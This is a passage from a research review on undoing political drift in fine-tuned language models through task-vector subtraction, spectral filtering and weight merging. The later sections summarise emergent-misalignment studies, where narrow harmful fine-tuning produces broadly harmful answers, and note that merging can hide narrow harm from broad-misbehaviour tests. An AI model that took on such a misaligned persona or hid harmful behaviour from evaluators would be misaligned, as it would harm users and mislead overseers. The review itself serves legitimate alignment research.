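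The results show that a combination of two task vectors can keep one thing a model learned and reverse another. They provide less support for the projection step itself. Writing α for the fraction Δ·i / i·i, the final weights are equal to

θ₀ + (γ₁ + αγ₂)i − γ₂Δ.

Because the search tunes γ₁, it could reach the same weights without the projection by choosing a different γ₁. The essential step was adding the instruction vector back. An earlier paper, *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), used a related approach to make LLaMA-7B more truthful and less toxic. It extracted the part of a bad adapter responsible for the fault and subtracted only that part.

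Reversing a trained preference is also a different problem from repairing drift. The experiment flips the preference that the developer trained, but a political repair has to preserve that preference, because it is the target stance. *Geometry of Values* does not test spillover to other issues. A closer test would train a model to prefer honesty to justice, measure how its choices between justice and autonomy shift, and then try to undo only that shift. The models also answered with a single letter, so the accuracy figures don't measure whether an edited model could still argue for its position.

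The researchers also tried to chain preferences. If a model can learn to prefer honesty to justice and justice to autonomy, adding the two preference vectors might make it prefer honesty to autonomy. Even after an extensive search for the best scaling factors, the combined models performed near chance. The preference vectors were nearly orthogonal, with angles above 80 degrees between them.

The nearly right angles between the preference vectors suggest that each preference is mostly learned separately, rather than built from shared directions for honesty, justice and autonomy. Suppose each value had its own direction in the weights, the three directions were equally long and perpendicular, and each preference were the difference between two of them. The vectors for "honesty over justice" and "justice over autonomy" would then be 120 degrees apart, because justice counts negatively in the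 first and positively in the second. If political stances were arranged like these preferences, they would have little in common for a projection to remove. Political issues may differ, however, because many of them line up along a left–right axis and these three conflicts do not.

### Right angles in the weights and independence in the answers

Projection makes the edited update perpendicular to u, but the answers can still drift. In the earlier two-weight example, the tax and immigration updates are already at right angles, so projecting one out of the other changes nothing and the policing answer still drifts.

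Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, gives a more general account. In the simplest version, a model computes a fixed list of internal features φ(x) for each input, and training changes only a final linear layer. If the model already answered a set of questions A correctly, then a later weight change Δ increases its error on them by

½ΔᵀΣΔ,

where Σ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over those questions. Σ records which features the questions activate, how strongly, and which of them occur together. For political drift, A would be the off-target questions and the base model's answers would count as correct. A weight change is harmless if it acts only on features that those questions never use.

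A right angle between two updates reliably shows that their effects on the answers are uncorrelated only if the questions activate every feature equally and independently. For example, the updates (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so projecting one out of the other changes nothing. But if some questions activate the first feature twice as strongly as the second, and the two features vary independently around zero, the updates' effects on those answers have a correlation of 0.6. In a small experiment on merging models of rotated digits, Störk found that taking Σ into account left a residual error of 0.032, compared with 0.38 for ordinary averaging.

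This suggests instead projecting out the directions that affect answers to off-target questions, which requires no ideology vector. In the two-weight example, projecting the policing gradient (1, 1) out of the tax update (1, 0) gives (0.5, −0.5), which leaves the policing answer unchanged. If tax answers depend only on the first weight, half of the update's effect on them remains. Gradient projection methods apply the same idea during training.

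This probably can't remove all the drift, because off-target questions involve too many features. *Unraveling LoRA Interference* (2025) collected the internal features of many inputs in the language model RoBERTa-large and found that they typically spanned every available dimension. An adapter that leaves all those inputs unaffected would therefore have to be zero. The paper instead restricts adapters before training so that they interfere less. An edit after training could likewise protect the features that matter most for off-target questions, but some drift would remain.

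Experiments on language models also show that angles between weight vectors are a poor guide to behaviour. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, added pairs of task vectors to Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models in varying amounts. For each combination, they compared the model's next-word probabilities with a prediction that assumes the two effects add. They expressed the gap as a percentage of the total change from the base model, so 0% means the effects add exactly.

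In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a code vector and a random direction of the same size added almost perfectly on code prompts, with a gap of about 0.4%. The gap was 2.5% for code and maths, 8.5% for code and safety, and 9.3% for two code vectors from separate training runs, though the last figure is partly due to doubling the same kind of change. A harmless random control therefore doesn't show that a meaningful direction would also be harmless, and vectors for two political issues would be more closely related than those for code and maths.

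The gap also depended on the topic and format of the prompt. With vectors of equal size, it was 6.0 percentage points larger for code and safety than for code and maths when the prompts were about code, but only 0.1 points larger when they were about maths. On a public set of code prompts, this difference was 6.9 points with plain text, 12.5 points with a chat template not used in the adapters' training, and 0.3 points with the training template. A companion study attributes the drop to the training template, which increases the vectors' own effects and so makes the same interference look small in comparison. A repaired political model could also show no drift in the format of its fine-tuning data but still drift in others, so a fair test needs several formats.

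Zhu and colleagues also found weak clusters among the task vectors in the 1.5B model and none in the 0.5B model, yet the difference between the pairs was about the same in both models. Measures based only on the weights did not predict interference between new pairs of tasks. The experiments only added vectors and mostly measured the first word of an answer, so they are indirect evidence about removing a political component.

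Two other studies support the same conclusion, but their evidence is weaker. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) combined adapters for different subjects in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and found that the angle between adapters only weakly predicted how well the combination worked. They suggest that adapters interact through shared nonlinear representations. However, the combined models answered only about 0.5% of the questions correctly in Llama and 1.2% in Mistral, which leaves almost no room for one combination to do better than another.

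Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, made the outputs of two adapters for an image generator exactly orthogonal by letting only one adapter contribute to each coordinate. Viewers judged whether the images showed both intended concepts, such as a particular dog and a particular toy. They preferred the orthogonal version to a control with random overlap in only 52.7% of cases, and preferred plain addition to the orthogonal version in 81.3%. Orthogonality in one layer may help so little because the next layer mixes the coordinates again.

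Liu and colleagues, however, report that a training penalty that makes the task vectors of image models more orthogonal also reduces interference. *LoRI* (2025) relies on the same principle for language-model adapters, which are nearly orthogonal with high probability because they are built from different high-dimensional matrices. But that orthogonality comes from how the adapters are built and is little evidence of what they have learned. Both methods also act before or during training, when the rest of the update can adapt to the constraint.

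*Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) proposes that forgetting depends on the smallest angle θ between two tasks' gradient subspaces, through the formula α(1 − cos²θ) + β. If α is positive, forgetting is greatest when the subspaces are at right angles. Even a theory based on angles therefore does not guarantee in general that orthogonal tasks won't interfere with each other.

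### Filtering by singular values

Spectral methods try to find the unwanted part of an update without using an ideology vector. They apply singular value decomposition to the update and keep or remove directions according to their singular values, which measure how strong each direction is.

Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) used this approach in *Ethos* to reduce toxicity. They trained one copy of a model on harmless comments to get an auxiliary vector, and another on toxic comments to get a toxic task vector. They then decomposed the weights of the harmless copy into singular directions and expressed the toxic task vector as coefficients on those directions. They argue that small coefficients reflect general knowledge the model already had, and large ones reflect the new, undesired behaviour. They kept only the large coefficients, subtracted the resulting vector from the model and added the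 auxiliary vector. The table shows the results for OPT-1.3B, including two partial versions of the method.

| Edit to OPT-1.3B | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 12.5 |
| Plain negation | 1.0% | 16.6 |
| Filter without the auxiliary vector | 1.5% | 16.6 |
| Auxiliary vector without the filter | 1.0% | 12.7 |
| Full method | 0.0% | 12.6 |

Nearly all of the improvement over plain negation comes from the auxiliary vector. Adding a harmless vector and subtracting a toxic one cancels much of what the two have in common, as a half-difference does, and this keeps the model fluent. The filter has almost no effect alone and improves results only a little when combined with the auxiliary vector. In a test on stereotypes in GPT-2, the full method did slightly better than plain negation on gender and religion but left more racial bias (60.5 compared with 59.2, where 50 is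 neutral).

The filter also assumes that large changes are undesired, which does not suit political drift. In a drifted model, the target stance is new too, so both the stance and the drift could produce large values, and the filter cannot separate them by size alone.

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) does the opposite and keeps the strong directions. Its method needs only the base and fine-tuned weights. It decomposes each matrix of the update and deletes every direction whose singular value is below a threshold, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median singular value. The threshold comes from a statistical result on separating a few strong signals from random noise. In one matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, the method kept 30 of 3,072 directions. The theory is that the kept directions carry the trained task, while the rest are noise that accumulated during training and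 damages other abilities.

The tests covered two models, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks, and used nine benchmarks unrelated to the training. On average, the method recovered 81% of the lost performance and kept 97% of the accuracy on the trained task. In the most extreme case, training Qwen3.5-4B on medical questions had cut its score on school-level maths from 93.0% to 1.1%, and the method restored about 88% of that loss. It also undid some changes in how models respond to risky requests. After training on a question-answering dataset, Qwen refused or only partly answered 15.6% of harmless prompts, up from 2.8%, and the method reduced this to 4.0%.

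This last result is the most relevant to politics, because refusing is closer to an attitude than to a skill. But fine-tuning also improved many of the unrelated benchmarks, and the method kept 73% of those accidental gains on average. Abro and Tahir count this as a success. These gains are still off-target changes, though, and the filter cannot distinguish them from an accidental shift to the right. If every training example pushes the model in the same ideological direction, the resulting component should be strong and structured. The filter keeps components of that kind, so political drift may survive even when random damage is removed.

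With LoRA, the method would do almost nothing. A rank-64 update to a matrix with thousands of rows and columns has at most 64 singular values above zero, so the median is zero, and so is the threshold. Apart from rounding errors, every direction of the update survives. The repair would therefore leave Graham and colleagues' Gemma models, whose drift came from LoRA training, unchanged. Abro and Tahir also describe work by Shuttleworth and colleagues, who found that LoRA adds "intruder" directions that are nearly orthogonal to those of the original weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues changed the strength of these directions after training and found that they cause forgetting. If political drift in LoRA models has a similar source, a repair would need to weaken particular structured directions, after identifying which carry the drift and which carry the target stance.

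## Merging the fine-tuned model with its base or with another model

Merging usually means taking a weighted average of two models' weights. A drifted model's own base is the simplest partner, because the developer already has it and doesn't need an estimate of the ideology component. If λ is the fine-tuned model's share of the average, the merged weights are

θ(λ) = (1 − λ)θ₀ + λθ_ft = θ₀ + λτ.

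The merged model is the base at λ = 0 and the fine-tuned model at λ = 1. Merging with the base is the same as subtracting part of the fine-tuned model's own task vector. Merging with any other model also adds that model's task vector, which may oppose the drift or add to it. The merging experiments cover topics such as mathematics, safety training, harmful advice and social bias, so they are indirect evidence about politics.

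### Halving the update

Under the linear approximation, the merge changes the answer to a question x by

f(x; θ(λ)) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ λ(τ·∇f(x; θ₀)).

The factor λ is the same for every question, so merging with the base can shrink the drift more than the target stance only if the model responds nonlinearly to the size of the update.

Merging removes a larger share of the drift than of the target shift if the target shift saturates first as λ increases. Suppose the shift on the target issue follows tanh(3λ), which rises steeply and then flattens, while the drift grows in proportion to λ. At λ = 0.5, the model keeps 91% of the target shift and 50% of the drift. At λ = 0.3, it keeps 72% and 30%. If the drift saturated instead, merging at λ = 0.5 would keep 91% of the drift and only half of the target shift. Saturation of the target shift seems more likely, because fine-tuning acts most strongly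 on the issue in the training data.

A bounded measure can produce saturation by itself. Suppose a model picks the right-leaning of two options with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the update moves z in proportion to λ. On taxation, fine-tuning moves z from −2 to 6, which raises the probability from 12% to nearly 100%. On policing, it moves z from −2 to −1, which raises the probability from 12% to 27%. Halving the update leaves z at 2 on taxation and −1.5 on policing. Target retention is then 87% and residual drift is 42%, although the merge halved both shifts in z.

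This selectivity is partly superficial. If a user's hostile wording lowers z by 3, the fine-tuned model still picks the right-leaning tax option 95% of the time, but the merged model picks it only 27% of the time. A fair test of a merged model should therefore include prompts that push against the target stance.

With LoRA adapters, the developer has to apply the merge weight λ to the product BA, not to both A and B. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that averaging the factors of two adapters separately gives one adapter's update a weight of λ² instead of λ and adds unwanted products of one adapter's B with the other's A. In a merge with the base, halving both A and B would leave only a quarter of the update.

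### Stepping back towards the base

Some trained skills do saturate. In *PEFT-Arena*, Huang, Peng and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics or medicine and measured how much general ability the models lost. They then moved the weights back towards the base in steps. For full fine-tuning and LoRA-type adapters, this often restored general ability while keeping much of the trained gain. They conclude that fine-tuning tends to overshoot the best compromise between the two.

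The path from the fine-tuned weights back to the base weights also matters. Huang and colleagues report exact figures for orthogonal fine-tuning, a method that rotates the weight matrices instead of adding an update to them. The table shows Qwen's scores after training on mathematics.

| Model | Mathematics | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 35.3% | 47.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 46.9% | 44.4% |
| Rotation scaled to about 55% | 45.8% | 48.6% |
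| Straight-line average, λ = 0.3 | 43.9% | 43.9% |

Reducing the rotation kept 90% of the gain in mathematics and more than restored general ability. The straight-line average kept 74% of the gain with only 30% of the weight change, so the gain did level off as the weight change grew. But general ability stayed slightly below the fine-tuned model's level, which shows that a smaller update does not necessarily reduce side effects.

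Huang and colleagues also compared merging with stopping training early. Checkpoints saved during training had a different trade-off from the merged models, and the researchers conclude that early stopping cannot match the best merged result. If political training behaves like training on mathematics, going back to an earlier checkpoint is a weaker alternative to merging for correcting political drift than it might seem.

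Instruction tuning makes models overconfident. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found that merging a tuned model with its pre-trained base can remove much of this overconfidence while removing little of the update. They mainly used spherical interpolation (SLERP), which follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. They measured overconfidence as the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Giving the base of Llama-3.1-8B a 10% share in the merge cut this gap from 0.198 to 0.074 on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Accuracy was 51.0%, compared with 50.7% for the instruction-tuned model and 46.5% for the base.

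Hu, Minixhofer and Collier report that in the same merges, toxicity increased as the weights moved towards the pre-trained model, because that model lacked the later safety training. To remove political drift, the fine-tuned model should be merged with the version from immediately before the political fine-tuning, because merging with an earlier version would also undo part of whatever training came in between.

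Fine-tuning a safety-trained model for a particular task often makes it less safe. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) addressed this without additional safety data by merging the fine-tuned model with the original. They report that merging preserves the original model's safety while still improving performance on the task, across various tasks, models and merging methods.

This is an encouraging precedent for merging a drifted model with its base, where the aim is also to undo a side effect while keeping what the model was trained to do. But refusals of harmful requests, an important part of safety, may be easier to restore than a political position. A model either refuses a request or complies, so a modest change in the weights can change the response, whereas a stance score can fall anywhere between its old and new values.

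Merging with the base can also fail after very long training. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) reports that accuracy on school-level maths changed smoothly across merges between SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct and versions of it fine-tuned on maths problems. Qwen2.5-Coder had far more additional training, and merges between it and Qwen2.5 did worse than both models. This held for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights, on coding and other tasks. Political fine-tuning on a few hundred answers is much closer to the SmolLM2 case.

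Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain why distance matters. If the slope of a model's error changes at a rate of at most K, the error at the midpoint of two models exceeds the average of their errors by no more than

(K/8)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖².

Models fine-tuned from the same base usually have similar weights, so the limit on the merged model's error is tight. Models trained from different random starting points may store the same features in different units, in which case averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. The limit applies only to error on the data a researcher chooses, so a merged model can predict text well and still have drifted politically.

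### Broad misbehaviour fades before the trained behaviour

Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. It resembles political drift more closely than lost skills do, because in both misalignment and drift, training a model on one subject changes its answers on others. *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (Zhou and Rodolà, 2026) tested whether merging weakens the broad behaviour and the trained one equally.

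The experiment used four public LoRA adapters, two for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and two for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each model, one adapter was trained on bad medical advice and the other on risky financial advice. The trained behaviour was giving harmful answers to questions in the adapter's field, and the broad behaviour was giving harmful answers to general questions, such as what to do about boredom. A judge model scored the answers. The base models gave no harmful answers of either kind, so retention is the rate of harmful answers after merging divided by the rate before.

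Zhou and Rodolà merged each adapter with an unrelated harmless one, the diluter, after scaling the diluter to the same size:

ΔW(λ) = (1 − λ)ΔW_adapter + λΔW_diluter.

λ is the diluter's share, so λ = 0.4 keeps 60% of the harmful adapter. In 28 comparisons, covering four adapters at seven values of λ, the broad behaviour faded significantly more than the trained behaviour in 22 and significantly less in none. Most of the six comparisons without a significant difference were at λ = 0.1, where the harmful adapter was barely diluted, or at high values of λ, where both behaviours had nearly disappeared.

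If political drift works the same way, merging would remove drift faster than the target stance. But merging also greatly weakened the trained behaviour. For Qwen's medical adapter at λ = 0.4, 10% of the broad behaviour and 37% of the trained behaviour remained. If both had shrunk in proportion to the adapter's share, 60% of each would have remained, so neither behaviour saturated as in the tanh example.

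Milder dilution gives a more useful compromise. In a smaller run with the same adapter at λ = 0.2, the model kept 70% of the trained behaviour and 55% of the broad behaviour. Before looking at the gaps, Zhou and Rodolà defined a practical range of λ = 0.1 to 0.3, in which the trained behaviour keeps at least half its strength on average. The gap was significant in 11 of 16 comparisons within this range.

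The diluter's content does not seem to explain the gap. After two more diluters were tested on the Llama adapters, one trained on mathematics and one on retrieval, 44 of the 56 comparisons in total showed a significant gap, again with no reversals. Random adapters of matched size had a similar but variable effect. With one random adapter, Qwen's medical adapter kept 67% of its trained behaviour and 38% of its broad behaviour, while its financial adapter kept 88% and 87%.

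These experiments don't quite test merging with the base, because a diluter adds changes of its own. The closest equivalent is to scale down the harmful adapter without adding anything. Zhou and Rodolà write that such a control supports the same conclusion, but they give no figures. All their merges use adapters, so the result may not hold for full fine-tuning.

They attribute the gap to redundancy. When they kept only a random subset of an adapter's weight changes, the trained behaviour survived better than the broad behaviour in all 30 tests. With 60% of the changes kept, about 30% of the trained behaviour remained in Qwen and 20% in Llama, compared with at most about 10% of the broad behaviour in either model. The update apparently encodes the trained behaviour more redundantly. Training directly on an issue could plausibly make a political stance redundant in the same way, but off-target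 political drift may be more robust than emergent misalignment because it often follows associations the base model already has.

The researchers see their result as a warning that if someone merges a suspicious adapter into a harmless mixture and tests only for broad misbehaviour, the test may find nothing even though the narrow harm remains. Losing the broad effect while keeping the narrow one would be useful when correcting political drift, because there the narrow behaviour is worth keeping.

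### Partners with the same lean

The outcome is very different when both models share the broad behaviour. Zhou and Rodolà merged the medical and financial adapters, which shared the broad behaviour but not their trained behaviours. The table shows how much of the broad behaviour remained after merging. For the shared case, 100% is the weighted average of the two adapters' own rates.

| Model and partner | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.5 |
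|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, partner shares the behaviour | 89% | 91% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| Qwen, harmless partner | 78% | 62% | 37% | 10% | 1% |
| Llama, partner shares the behaviour | 92% | 86% | 88% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama, harmless partner | 77% | 45% | 19% | 5% | 1% |

Across all seven mixing weights, the merged models kept 83% to 96% of the shared behaviour. Merging two political fine-tunes with the same lean would plausibly keep that lean too, even if the models learned it from different issues. In the simplified account of fine-tuning, averaging a right-leaning tax update with a right-leaning immigration update halves each issue's own stance but leaves the ideology component c at full strength. The merge would weaken the target stance more than the drift, when a repair needs to do the reverse.

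Experiments on smaller models support the conjecture. Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, taught copies of BERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and planted a different shortcut in each copy's training data, such as an artificial word that always marked a positive review. A model averaged from six copies lost almost all the shortcuts and classified ordinary reviews slightly better than the individual copies did. When two copies had learned the same shortcut, the averaged model mostly kept it.

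Zaman and colleagues also trained one tweet classifier with a bias related to the author's age and another with a bias related to gender, each on data balanced for the other attribute. Merging the two reduced the difference in predictions between age groups from 0.185 to 0.063 and between genders from 0.122 to 0.047, while lowering accuracy by about half a percentage point. They warn that merging cannot remove a bias that all the merged models share. If only one of the models has the target stance, that stance is as vulnerable to forgetting as these biases were.

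Merging separately trained adapters can fail to reproduce what joint training produces, which could be useful to developers who want several separate stances. Zhou and Rodolà studied adapters trained to answer questions about another model's activations. An adapter trained on two tasks together could extract a hidden word in 23.7% of cases, but no merge of adapters trained on the tasks separately exceeded 12.6%. If some political drift appears only when a model learns several issues together, training the stances separately and merging them might avoid that drift. It would not avoid drift that an issue causes on its own, as training on crime and training on guns each did in GPT-3.5.

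### Partners with the opposite lean

Merging with a partner that has the opposite bias could cancel the drift instead of diluting it, but the result depends on which issues the partner learned. Suppose again that the tax update has a tax-specific part of 4 and an ideology component of 3, so it shifts the model by 7 on taxation and 3 on other issues. The table shows what happens when the model is averaged equally with different partners, assuming that effects add and that the partners learned with the same strength.

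| Partner | Taxation | Target retention | Policing | Immigration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 100% | 3 | 3 |
| Base model | 3.5 | 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Right-leaning immigration model | 5 | 71% | 3 | 5 |
| Left-leaning immigration model | 2 | 29% | 0 | −2 |
| Left-leaning tax model | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Merging with the left-leaning tax model cancels everything, including the target stance on tax. Merging with the left-leaning immigration model removes the drift on policing but adds a left-leaning stance on immigration. It also leaves little of the tax stance, because averaging halves the tax-specific part and cancels the general ideology that also supported it. Adding the two updates instead of averaging them would raise retention of the tax stance to 57% but double the unwanted stance on immigration.

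Opposite biases in real models cancel less neatly when the models are merged. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *3DM*, using models that decide whether a post with a picture is sarcastic. They trained one copy of InternVL-2.5-8B on labels from a model that classifies too many posts as sarcastic, and another on labels from a model that classifies too few that way. Their bias ratio is the share of sincere posts that a model classifies as sarcastic minus the share of sarcastic posts that it misses, so a model with equal error rates scores 0. The two copies scored +0.628 and −0.588.

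If the biases had averaged like the weights, the merged model would have scored about +0.02. It scored −0.194, so merging removed much of the bias but left the model leaning toward "no". Accuracy rose from 54.3% and 64.4% in the two copies to 68.8% in the merged model. However, the task had correct answers, and there was no trained opinion to preserve.

A second test in *3DM* averaged the original LLaVA-1.5-7B, which favoured "yes" with a bias ratio of +0.765, and a copy tuned towards "no", which scored −0.279. This is the same as merging a fine-tuned model with its base at λ = 0.5. The merged model scored −0.573, lower than both original scores, so moving halfway back towards the base roughly doubled the bias towards "no". A developer cannot assume that a merged model's bias will fall between those of the two models, and has to measure each merged model separately.

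### Why more elaborate merging rules may not help

Researchers designed several merging rules to stop models with different skills from interfering with each other. TIES discards the smallest changes in each task vector, finds whether the positive or negative changes to each weight have the larger total magnitude, and averages only the changes with that sign. DARE randomly sets a share p of the changes to zero and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected update the same.

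TIES is poorly suited to cancelling opposed biases. If one model changes a weight by +0.5 and the other by −0.4, plain averaging leaves +0.05, while TIES keeps the +0.5 and ignores the other change. In the sarcasm experiment with InternVL, TIES left a bias ratio of −0.466, compared with −0.199 for DARE and −0.194 for plain averaging. The method proposed in *3DM* reached −0.110 by dropping changes more often when they nearly cancel and keeping every change the two models agree on.

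TIES looks more selective than plain averaging at diluting a broad behaviour, but this is partly because it removes more of both the broad and the trained behaviour at the same λ. In Zhou and Rodolà's comparison on Qwen at λ = 0.2, TIES left 26% of the broad behaviour and 50% of the trained behaviour, while plain averaging left 55% and 70%. At λ = 0.3, plain averaging also left 50% of the trained behaviour, along with 34% of the broad behaviour. When the two methods kept the same amount of trained behaviour, TIES therefore left about 8 percentage points less of the broad behaviour, though the sample of answers was fairly small. DARE behaved much like plain averaging.

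The broadest comparison of merging rules concerns social bias. Shirafuji, Saito and Kimura (2025), in *An Empirical Survey of Model Merging Algorithms for Social Bias Mitigation*, tested seven rules on 13 models from the GPT, LLaMA and Qwen families. They had no unbiased model to use as a partner, so they made one by training a copy on stereotyped sentences and reversing the weight change. With v as the vector from that training, the partner is θ₀ − v. Plain averaging then gives

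(1 − α)θ₀ + α(θ₀ − v) = θ₀ − αv,

which is negation with a separately trained vector, apart from a small rescaling of the partner. The study is therefore further evidence about subtraction as much as about merging.

Plain averaging and SLERP reduced bias modestly on all three tests. A rule called Nearswap, which mixes weights more strongly where the two models are similar, usually reduced it further. The researchers recommend SLERP with α between 0.2 and 0.3 as the best compromise. TIES and two other rules sometimes overcorrected, so that the models favoured answers that contradict stereotypes.

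Four of the seven rules also badly damaged the models' reading and reasoning. On ReCoRD, a reading test, the original models averaged 0.854. Plain averaging at α = 0.5 lowered this to 0.823, SLERP to 0.755, and TIES to 0.214. Some of this damage may come from the software settings rather than the rules. TIES gave identical scores at α = 0.1 and α = 0.5 on all eight ability tests, so the mixing weight evidently had no effect.

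### A partner that shares only the target stance

The results on shared behaviour suggest merging the fine-tuned model with a model that expresses the target stance but has the opposite ideology. For a low-tax stance, a developer could train one copy of the model on conservative arguments for low taxes and another on progressive ones, such as the burden that sales taxes place on poor households. If the two updates are s + c and s − c, where s is the tax-specific part and c is the ideology component, averaging them leaves all of s and removes c.

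This is only a proposal, and it has difficulties. Some stances have few convincing opposing arguments, and the two copies may not learn equally strong ideologies. The average also loses any support c gave to the target stance. The developer could instead train a single model on both sets of arguments, and Zaman and colleagues' results don't clearly favour merging. Training on the combined tweets left less gender bias than merging did (0.033 compared with 0.047) but more age bias (0.099 compared with 0.063).

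## Whether a weight edit removes a disposition or only hides it

Subtraction and projection can remove drift and keep the target stance only if different parts of the update carry them. A model trained on right-leaning tax answers may instead have learned to answer as a conservative would, so its positions on taxation and policing both come from the same disposition. Subtracting that disposition would remove the tax stance too. An edit that seems to remove the drift and keep the stance might only have hidden the drift on the test questions.

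The experiments on this problem concern emergent misalignment, so they are indirect evidence about politics.

### Two accounts of broad effects from narrow training

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf contrasts two explanations. One, the inference account, is that training examples serve as evidence about who is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), develops this idea most fully. They propose that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during pre-training, and that later training refines the one it plays as the assistant. To predict the effect of a training example, they ask what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code should make the assistant more malicious in general.

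On the accumulation account, training on a narrow task has broad effects because some of the weights it changes for that task also affect unrelated answers.

The accounts imply different results for subtraction. If the drift is an accumulated side effect, some of the weight changes that cause it may not contribute to the target stance, and an edit aimed at those changes could undo them. If the drift comes from a change in the model's picture of the speaker, that change produces both the trained and the untrained answers, so an edit would tend to weaken both or neither. These are only tendencies, because side effects can depend on weights that the stance also needs, and a model that has mostly learned to play a conservative may still have learned some tax arguments separately.

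Graham and colleagues' political results don't clearly favour either account. Training GPT-4.1 to express a taste for country music greatly increased its agreement with the AfD. This is easier to explain as an inference about the speaker than as a side effect of shared policy knowledge. But five right-leaning economics answers in a prompt are also evidence about the speaker, and they hardly changed the model's other positions.

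*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the further possibility that harmful fine-tuning erodes the representations a model uses to tell characters apart. When the misaligned models answered questionnaires in character, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers varied more between repetitions. Something similar might explain why Graham and colleagues' right-tuned economics model gave more extreme answers to both hard-right and hard-left questions. If a model has lost the ability to tell characters apart, subtracting an ideology vector would not restore it, though merging with the base model might.

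### Removing a persona during training

Nadaf looked for a persona inside Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model first wrote an answer under a neutral prompt. Nadaf then ran that answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The answer was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description of the speaker.

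Nadaf repeated this in medicine, finance, sports and code, and kept the four strongest directions in each field as that field's persona subspace. On a scale from 0 to 1, these subspaces overlapped by 0.513 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. About 82% of their shared part lay outside a matching subspace for writing style.

The main experiment fine-tuned the model on narrow harmful data while projecting the persona subspace out of its activations throughout training. A judge model rated 27.7% of the answers to general questions as misaligned without the projection and 0.0% with it. Projecting out a random subspace of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%, so the effect depended on which directions were removed.

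The narrow behaviour disappeared too. Narrow adherence, a score for how well the model learned the bad advice it was trained on, fell from 0.902 to 0.000. In a political repair, this would mean that the model lost both the drift and the behaviour the developer wanted to train. A developer can get that result more easily by restoring the base weights.

This result fits the idea of a single disposition, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because both figures depend on the same judge's alignment scores. Anything that improves all the answers therefore lowers both figures. Nadaf also did not test whether the model could still portray a bad character on request, a more general ability that the projection may have removed.

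Injecting the persona subspace into the original model, which had no harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. A random vector of the same size produced none. The persona can therefore cause broad misalignment, but it may not be the only cause, because when Nadaf projected the subspace out of an already misaligned model as it wrote its answers, misalignment fell by only 36% (95% confidence interval 17% to 52%).

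Other researchers have found similarly partial effects in finished models. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, cut a Qwen2.5 model's misalignment from 21% to 10% by removing its own persona direction from the activations. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, studied three harmful fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-3B and found that the same three attention heads ranked among the five most important in each. Replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's cut misalignment from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one.

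### Directions that work in activations but not in weights

Nadaf also applied the projection to the weight updates, so that the matrices that write to the residual stream (the running set of activations that every layer reads and adds to) could no longer change along the persona subspace. The share of misaligned answers barely changed, at 26.6% compared with 26.7% in ordinary training. The model still learned most of the narrow behaviour (0.819 compared with 0.902).

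The weight changes of misaligned models do have something in common, but it seems to lie elsewhere. Nadaf took three public LoRA fine-tunes, trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, and found eight output directions that their updates shared, which Nadaf calls the write core. In a new harmful fine-tune, 17% of the squared weight change was in these directions, about a hundred times the share expected by chance.

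Blocking the write core during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers only slightly, from 22.6% to 20.9%, and made the model much worse at portraying a bad character on request. Blocking eight random directions did not cause that loss. Even a set of directions taken from real weight updates may therefore contain an ability that the developer wants to keep.

### Three edits after training

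Nadaf then tried to remove the disposition by editing weights without further training. These tests used a margin rather than judgments of written answers. The margin is the log-probability of a prepared misaligned answer minus that of a prepared aligned one, measured in nats. A rise of one nat multiplies the misaligned answer's probability relative to the aligned one's by about 2.7.

Nadaf used a weight edit to test whether a general disposition to be bad can be separated from the ability to depict bad characters. Nadaf estimated a direction for each in the original model, removed the overlap from the disposition's direction, and deleted the rest from six weight matrices. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, but the edit did not selectively reduce the disposition. The margin for broad misalignment fell by 0.23 nats and the margin for depicting bad characters fell by 0.46, though the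 difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

The edit closest to a political repair subtracted the persona component from the updates of the three public fine-tunes. Fine-tuning had raised the broad margin by about 30 nats in each model, and the subtraction lowered it by 0.03 to 0.15 nats. The margin for the narrow behaviour fell further in the medical and sports models, by about 0.27 and 0.26 nats, so any selective effect was mostly on the narrow behaviour rather than the broad one the edit was meant to reduce.

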